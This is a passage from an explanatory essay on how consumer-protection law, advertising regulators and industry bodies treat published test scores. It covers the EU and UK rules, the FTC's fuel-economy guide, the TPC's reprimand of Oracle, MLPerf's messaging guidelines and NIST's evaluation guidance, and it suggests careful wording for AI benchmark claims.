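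The company's best reply may be that the harm came from information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper mistakenly advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because software produces its advice, and the new directive covers software, but courts have yet to decide whether to treat that advice like a newspaper's or like a fault in software.

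The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost money after a chatbot missed a clause in a contract would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### The United Kingdom

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to match the seller's description. Public statements about its specific characteristics also help determine whether its quality is satisfactory, with exceptions similar to the three in the EU directive. A company can't exclude these rights in its terms.

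It is less clear that an online chatbot is "digital content", which the Act defines as data produced and supplied in digital form. A court might treat it as a service. A company's statement about a service becomes part of the contract only if the consumer took it into account, for example when deciding to buy. If chatbots are services, someone who never saw Model X's score would have no claim based on it, and British law would be closer to the American courts that require knowledge or reliance. People who use a free chatbot generally fall outside the Act's rules on digital content, because providing personal data doesn't count as paying. Injury claims in Britain still fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is unsettled whether software that people use online is a product under that law.

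The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, where it previously had to go to court. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The Act prohibits misleading information that is likely to affect consumers' decisions, so a misleading exam score could lead to such a fine.

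Most complaints about a single advertisement go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's regulator. It can't impose fines, but it can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement and refer persistent offenders to the authorities. Like the FTC, it expects advertisers to hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* applies this rule to AI assistants. For example, the maker of an app that estimates nutrition from a photo of a meal would need evidence that the app is accurate. The ASA also advises companies not to imply that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and strongly discourages claims that such apps are suitable for emergencies.

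ASA's *AI as a marketing term* warns that advertisers who build on somebody else's model can't simply blame its developer if their product doesn't work as promised. A British health app that copied Model X's exam score into its own advertisement would therefore need evidence about the app itself.

Terms of use are a weak defence here too. Lewis Silkin's *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool* (2026) describes a YouTube advertisement for the video tool PixVideo, with the words "Erase anything", that showed the tool removing part of a young woman's clothing. The company replied that its terms prohibited nude and sexually explicit content, but the ASA upheld the complaints, which concerned harm and offence rather than accuracy.

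The British ruling closest to a benchmark claim concerns Maxxing, an app that offers plans for improving one's looks. Its advertisements showed a teenage boy with an "attractiveness" score of 39 and a man with a score of 93 after using the app. The ASA found that the rising scores strengthened the impression that the app would change people's appearance, and treated the before-and-after pictures as objective claims. The company didn't respond to the investigation, so the ASA had no evidence that the pictures were genuine or the results typical, and it ruled that the advertisements were misleading. A developer with a properly recorded exam result would have some evidence to submit.

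## How can a developer report a score without promising too much?

A developer with good evidence for a score still has to decide how to word the claim. The car, database and AI chip industries already have written rules for advertising test results, and most of those rules would work for a language model's exam score with few changes.

### One official test for every car

The U.S. Code (2017) requires every new car in the United States to carry a label with its fuel economy, its estimated annual fuel cost and the range of fuel economy among comparable cars from all manufacturers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the test. Carmakers run most of the tests, and the EPA checks a sample.

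A car has no single fuel economy, just as a chatbot has no single accuracy. The EPA deals with this by rating city and highway driving separately, then combining them in a fixed mix of 55% city and 45% highway. Because miles per gallon (MPG) divides distance by fuel, the combined figure is

$$\text{combined} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.55}{\text{city}} + \dfrac{0.45}{\text{highway}}}$$

A car rated at 19 MPG in the city and 31 on the highway has a combined rating of 23. Few people drive exactly the mix of city and highway miles behind the combined rating, but the EPA uses the same mix for every car, so buyers can compare them.

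The FTC has advised carmakers on how to advertise these figures since 1975. The current version is the Federal Register's *Guide Concerning Fuel Economy Advertising for New Automobiles* (2017). The guide doesn't have the force of law, but a company that ignores it risks a deception case. Its main points translate easily:

| Advice to carmakers | What it prevents | Equivalent for an AI score |
|---|---|---|
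| Write "EPA estimate", not "gets 40 MPG" | Drivers expecting to get that mileage themselves | "Scored 90% in our test", not "is 90% accurate" |
| Name the type of driving | Buyers taking a highway figure for all driving | Name the type of question |
| Match the figure to the claim, so "great in town" needs the city rating | A strong result supporting a claim about something else | Don't put an exam score next to a claim about advising patients |
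| Name the class of car in a comparison | A sports car that beats only other sports cars seeming to beat all cars | Name the rival models and their test setups |
| Use the rating of the version in the advertisement | An economy version lending its rating to the ordinary one | Publish the score of the product on sale |
| Explain "up to" | Buyers crediting every version with the best version's rating | Say when a score is the best of several versions or settings |

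A carmaker that wants to cite a fuel economy figure from a non-EPA test has to name the source, describe how the test conditions differed from the EPA's, and display the EPA figure much more prominently. In print, the EPA figure should be at least twice as large as the other figure. The EPA figure can't go in a footnote unless every mention of fuel economy does. These rules reduce the benefit of looking for a test that gives a higher number.

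The FTC tested some of this wording on consumers. Of the people who read that a car was rated at 25 MPG "on the highway according to the EPA estimate", 74.6% correctly took this to mean highway driving. But when asked what mileage they would get if they used the car for all their driving, 20.7% chose 25 MPG. Two consumer groups argued that a highway figure alone therefore misleads a significant minority, and that advertisers should have to give the city figure too. In their own telephone survey, 43% of people said that learning the city figure would affect their interest in the car.

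The FTC continued to allow single figures. It replied that some of the 20.7% probably drive mostly on highways, that others may have guessed, and that the law requires only the information needed to prevent deception, not everything a buyer might find useful. That is reasonable for cars, because Americans have seen city and highway ratings for decades. The consumer groups' argument is stronger for AI, since few people have a sense of how much a model's exam score differs from its performance in conversation. If a developer knows of a weaker result on a task closer to what its customers do, it should print that result next to the exam score.

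Carmakers also get legal protection in return. Under *49 USC 32908*, the required disclosure of fuel economy "does not establish a warranty" under federal or state law, so a carmaker can publish an exact figure without owing money to every driver who gets less. The original wording more explicitly ruled out any express or implied warranty that drivers would achieve the figure "under conditions of actual use". According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the editors who later reorganised the law dropped those words as surplus.

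This protection applies to warranty claims but not to claims of deception. In *Paduano v. American Honda* (2009), the owner of a hybrid car sued because its mileage was far below the EPA estimate. A California appeals court rejected his warranty claims but let him pursue claims for deceptive advertising, because Honda's brochure had also suggested that he could drive the hybrid like a conventional car and save on fuel.

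### Database companies and Oracle's advertisement

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is an industry body that defines speed tests for databases and polices how companies quote the results. Its policies require that a knowledgeable non-expert be able to check a claim using public information. The claim must link to each result and give the date on which it was current, so that companies can't keep advertising an old record as if it still stood. Any qualifications must be about as legible as the claim itself. An independent auditor or a review board certifies each result before publication. The company being tested chooses its auditor from the council's list, which leaves some room for leniency.

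The council doesn't allow companies to advertise estimates, even accurate ones. In one of its examples, a company claims an estimated 40,000 transactions a minute and later measures 41,000. The company has still broken the rules, though less seriously than if it had measured only 35,000.

Oracle broke this rule in August 2009 with advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that claimed "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a published IBM result and promised the evidence on 14 October. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) explains that Oracle had no official result when the advertisements appeared. The council told Oracle to withdraw them and fined it $10,000, a figure reported in eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). Oracle and Sun published a result above IBM's that autumn, but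 a buyer who read the advertisement in August could not check the claim.

The fine was tiny compared with the cost of advertising in those publications. Under the council's current policies it would be smaller still, at most $2,000 for a member's first major violation, and only a repeat within four years can bring a fine of $10,000. The council can also publicise a violation or expel the member, but its action against Oracle did not settle the matter. *Oracle Rapped for Misleading Advertising* (Taft, 2012) reports that the National Advertising Division later recommended that Oracle drop performance claims for another computer system. IBM had complained both times, according to Taft and iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*, and self-regulation works partly because rivals check each other's advertisements.

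### MLPerf and control of the name

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that mostly measure how fast computer systems train or run AI models. MLCommons, the industry group behind it, uses the MLPerf trademark to control how companies quote results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs a test without submitting the result for review to put the word "unverified" next to each score and to name the system, benchmark and version number. The company may compare only results from compatible versions, and must point out differences such as the number of chips, since a machine could otherwise look faster because it is bigger.

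A company that breaks the rules must take the material down within three business days of hearing from MLCommons. MLCommons can also publicise the violation, refuse the company's future submissions or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

MLCommons is stricter about AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. Companies can practise on it privately, but the *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow them to publish only the official result. This stops a developer from advertising the best of many practice results, as Meta could have done after testing 27 private variants on LMArena.

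Most AI benchmarks have no such owner. Anyone can download the MMLU questions and publish a score, and nobody is responsible for checking the advertisement. Misleading claims are also easier to prevent for hardware and databases, because "transactions per minute" means much the same in an advertisement as in the test. A reader may take a medical exam score as a sign of medical ability, and a benchmark owner can't prevent that mistake by checking that the score is genuine and the comparison fair.

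### Matching the claim to the evidence

*AI Validity Frameworks*, a short commentary from the law firm Reed Smith, describes a framework from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). HAI objects that developers often test a model on something narrow and then make broad claims about it. Its framework requires evidence that matches the claim and the intended use. By this standard, a developer could use an exam result to claim that a chatbot answers exam questions well. To claim that it helps people decide whether to see a doctor, the developer would need a study like Bean's, in which people use the chatbot to make that decision. The commentary advises buyers to ask suppliers for relevant test results and to try several suppliers' tools on real data.

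NIST opened its draft guidance on the testing itself, AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

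The network tells testers to define the ability they want to measure before they start, and to acknowledge what the test leaves out. They should also document whether the benchmark measures that ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later result. A medical licensing exam, for example, is related to a chatbot's ability to advise patients, but Bean and colleagues found that it didn't predict how well users did. A marketing department could easily use this documentation to write an honest claim.

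The network's advice also helps with the argument over harnesses. Under it, testers should mark every model's answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. They should record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The advice doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it includes no rule for what a company may say in an advertisement.

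Another NIST publication, AI 800-3 from February 2026, explains how to state uncertainty. It separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions outside that set. Customers ask new questions, so the second kind of accuracy matters more to them. Martínez ran GPT-4 on one bar exam 50 times, which measured its accuracy on that exam precisely but left its accuracy on similar questions uncertain by about 6 points either way. NIST recommends a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, the method in many cases measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

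An average can also hide how consistent a model is. A model that scores 90% might always get the same 90% of tasks right, or it might get each task right nine times out of ten. If someone repeats one task three times, the first model has a 90% chance of getting it right every time, but the second has only a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on reliability from 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. A developer could report consistency by running each question several times and publishing the share the model always gets right.

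Mondal and Bhardwaj want shared reporting standards like CONSORT, the checklist for reporting clinical trials, and separate results for different users. In their invented example, a company is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant that passes 89% of coding tests and with which engineers finish tickets 32% faster. Those figures don't show whether junior engineers learn less or security engineers inherit more flaws, even though they make the assistant look ready.

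Reporting results separately for each type of task would also help. Jung and colleagues found that model rankings on LMArena changed with the type of prompt, and that about 30% of the prompts were about software and programming. First place there partly reflects what programmers like, which matters to a novelist choosing a writing assistant.

NIST may soon offer guidance on measuring what a product does for people. On 24 November 2026, it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with AI's help.

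### What 2026 launch documents disclose

Developers already follow some of this advice, though often not in the part of the document that most people read. Three examples from 2026:

| Document | What it discloses | What is missing or hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra (September) | The adapted harness behind the ARC-AGI-3 score; each score is the highest at any effort level; ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly | The 99.9% is in the second paragraph and the harness is in a footnote; "slightly" doesn't tell subscribers how many points they might lose |
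| Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Known limitations, including hallucinations | The test methods are on another page |
| OpenAI's post on ChatGPT for Healthcare (November) | A slogan, "Stronger clinical answers, everywhere teams work" | The slogan gives no test or point of comparison; the duty to verify answers is in the service terms |

If the FTC's guide for carmakers were applied by analogy to the Astra post, OpenAI would have to print the standard score of 62.7% in type twice as large as the 99.9%. That seems too strict, since either score could be the right one for a particular buyer. It would be fairer to give both scores the same prominence, as in "62.7% with the standard setup, 99.9% with ours." This wording is short enough for the post's second paragraph and still impressive.

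The healthcare slogan resembles "great gas mileage", a claim the FTC advises carmakers to accompany with the official mileage estimate. OpenAI could likewise say which earlier product its answers improve on, for what kind of clinical question, and by how much.

Google's practice of distinguishing its own scores from those it took from ARC Prize is worth copying. Every launch table could label each score "our test", "rival's own test" or "outside test", much as MLPerf uses the label "unverified". Such labels would have shown readers of Marie's four launch tables that the numbers didn't come from one experiment.

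### Rewriting the bar exam claim

"Passes the bar exam at the 90th percentile" leaves out who the other candidates were, how the test worked and what it didn't cover. OpenAI could have written this about GPT-4:

> The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam. The most common pass mark is 270. We estimate that 62% of first-time test takers score lower. Researchers marked the written answers without the official rubric. GPT-4 got 76% of the 200 multiple-choice questions right, and would probably get between 70% and 82% on a new set. We have not tested whether ChatGPT gives sound legal advice or prepares reliable court documents.

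The pass mark lets readers interpret the score without a comparison group. The percentile compares GPT-4 with first-time candidates instead of the February group, and it is called an "estimate" because Martínez had to infer the spread of the first-time candidates' scores. The developer can put the exact prompts in the system card but must publish them somewhere, because GPT-4 scored lower with a plainer prompt in Martínez's test.

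The margin of error covers only the multiple-choice half. The exam has just eight written tasks, and untrained markers graded them, so any margin for the total of 298 would be a guess and is better left out.

That paragraph is too long for a billboard. A shorter version is "Scored 298 on a simulated bar exam (most common pass mark: 270). Not tested on clients' legal problems." It states a past fact the company can prove, and its last sentence makes it harder to argue that the advertisement implied good legal advice. The company would still be liable for a false score. Nobody has tested whether a sentence like that changes what people expect from a chatbot.

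### Objections to careful claims

A company that writes like this may lose customers to a rival that boasts. The experiments on trust suggest that the loss might be small, because a stated accuracy had only a modest effect on how often people followed a model. But those people were using a model, and a headline score may matter more to someone choosing which one to buy. Shared rules help because they bind the boastful rival too. Without them, a careful company can still complain to the National Advertising Division or sue, if it is willing to have its own claims examined.

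Long caveats also go unread. In the FTC's fuel economy research, most people understood the eight-word qualification "on the highway according to the EPA estimate". A short qualification inside the claim is likely to work better than a general warning elsewhere, and the FTC's advice on disclosures also favours this approach. But one reader in five still expected the highway figure in all their driving, so some people will misunderstand even a good qualification.

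If a government required particular wording alongside a score, developers could object on free-speech grounds. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertisements if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Court was less tolerant in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices at pregnancy centres, where it objected that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would need a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. A rule that anyone who advertises a score must name the test and the setup would probably survive a challenge. It would resemble Texas's requirement that Pieces Technologies explain its metrics. A long compulsory warning about the dangers of AI would be much easier to challenge.

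A company that published no scores out of caution would also mislead people, because users who don't know that a tool is good may ignore it. In Nairobi, clinicians seldom followed AI Consult's advice in full, although experts approved of most of its red alerts. Publishing only good results causes a different problem. The fuel economy label solves both problems because carmakers have to publish the figure for every car, including inefficient ones. The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's duty to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems.

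### Who should make the rules

Self-regulation is the quickest option. MLCommons can have a misleading claim taken down in three days, while a lawsuit might take years. The people who write the rules also understand the tests. But the rules bind only companies that join or want to use the benchmark's name, and the penalties are small. Oracle's fine was $10,000, while Hyundai and Kia agreed in 2014 to pay the US government $100 million for overstating the fuel economy of about 1.2 million cars and understating their greenhouse gas emissions.

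Outside testing gives buyers a score that the seller didn't produce. Wohnig and colleagues propose a test similar to a human licensing exam, with secret questions, an identical sealed computing environment for every model, and signed records of each answer. The organisers would retire some questions after every round and publish percentile ranks and results by subject. This would make contamination and selective reporting much harder, but would be expensive because somebody has to keep writing good questions.

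NIST began a smaller version in the summer of 2026. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the agency tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis. NIST (2026) also sought comments until October on a draft about customised tests. But outside tests don't control what companies advertise. IntelliVision's face recognition software had gone through a respected NIST test, and the company advertised top accuracy anyway.

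A legal safe harbour modelled on fuel economy ratings would prescribe an official test and wording, and provide that the published figure creates no warranty. This would suit general chatbots poorly. The EPA could settle on 55% city driving because there are only a few ways to drive a car, but nobody can name a typical mix of chatbot questions that would suit both a programmer and a patient. Cars also change slowly, while AI models can master a benchmark within months. Even a fixed official test invites cheating. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised the emissions test and ran cleaner during it.

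A safe harbour could work for narrow tools, such as software that transcribes medical dictation or finds missing clauses in contracts. Congress should then restore the original fuel economy wording, so that a company is protected only from the claim that it promised every user the advertised result "under conditions of actual use". With shorter wording, a company might argue that even a false score creates no warranty. The company should also lose the protection if it adds broader claims, as Honda did in its brochure.

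Developers would gain little from this now, because no American court appears to have enforced a benchmark score as a warranty. Buyers would gain more, mostly from the official test and the standard wording. But they could no longer argue that a score describes the product they are paying for, so Congress would have to make sure the official test resembled the work the tool does.
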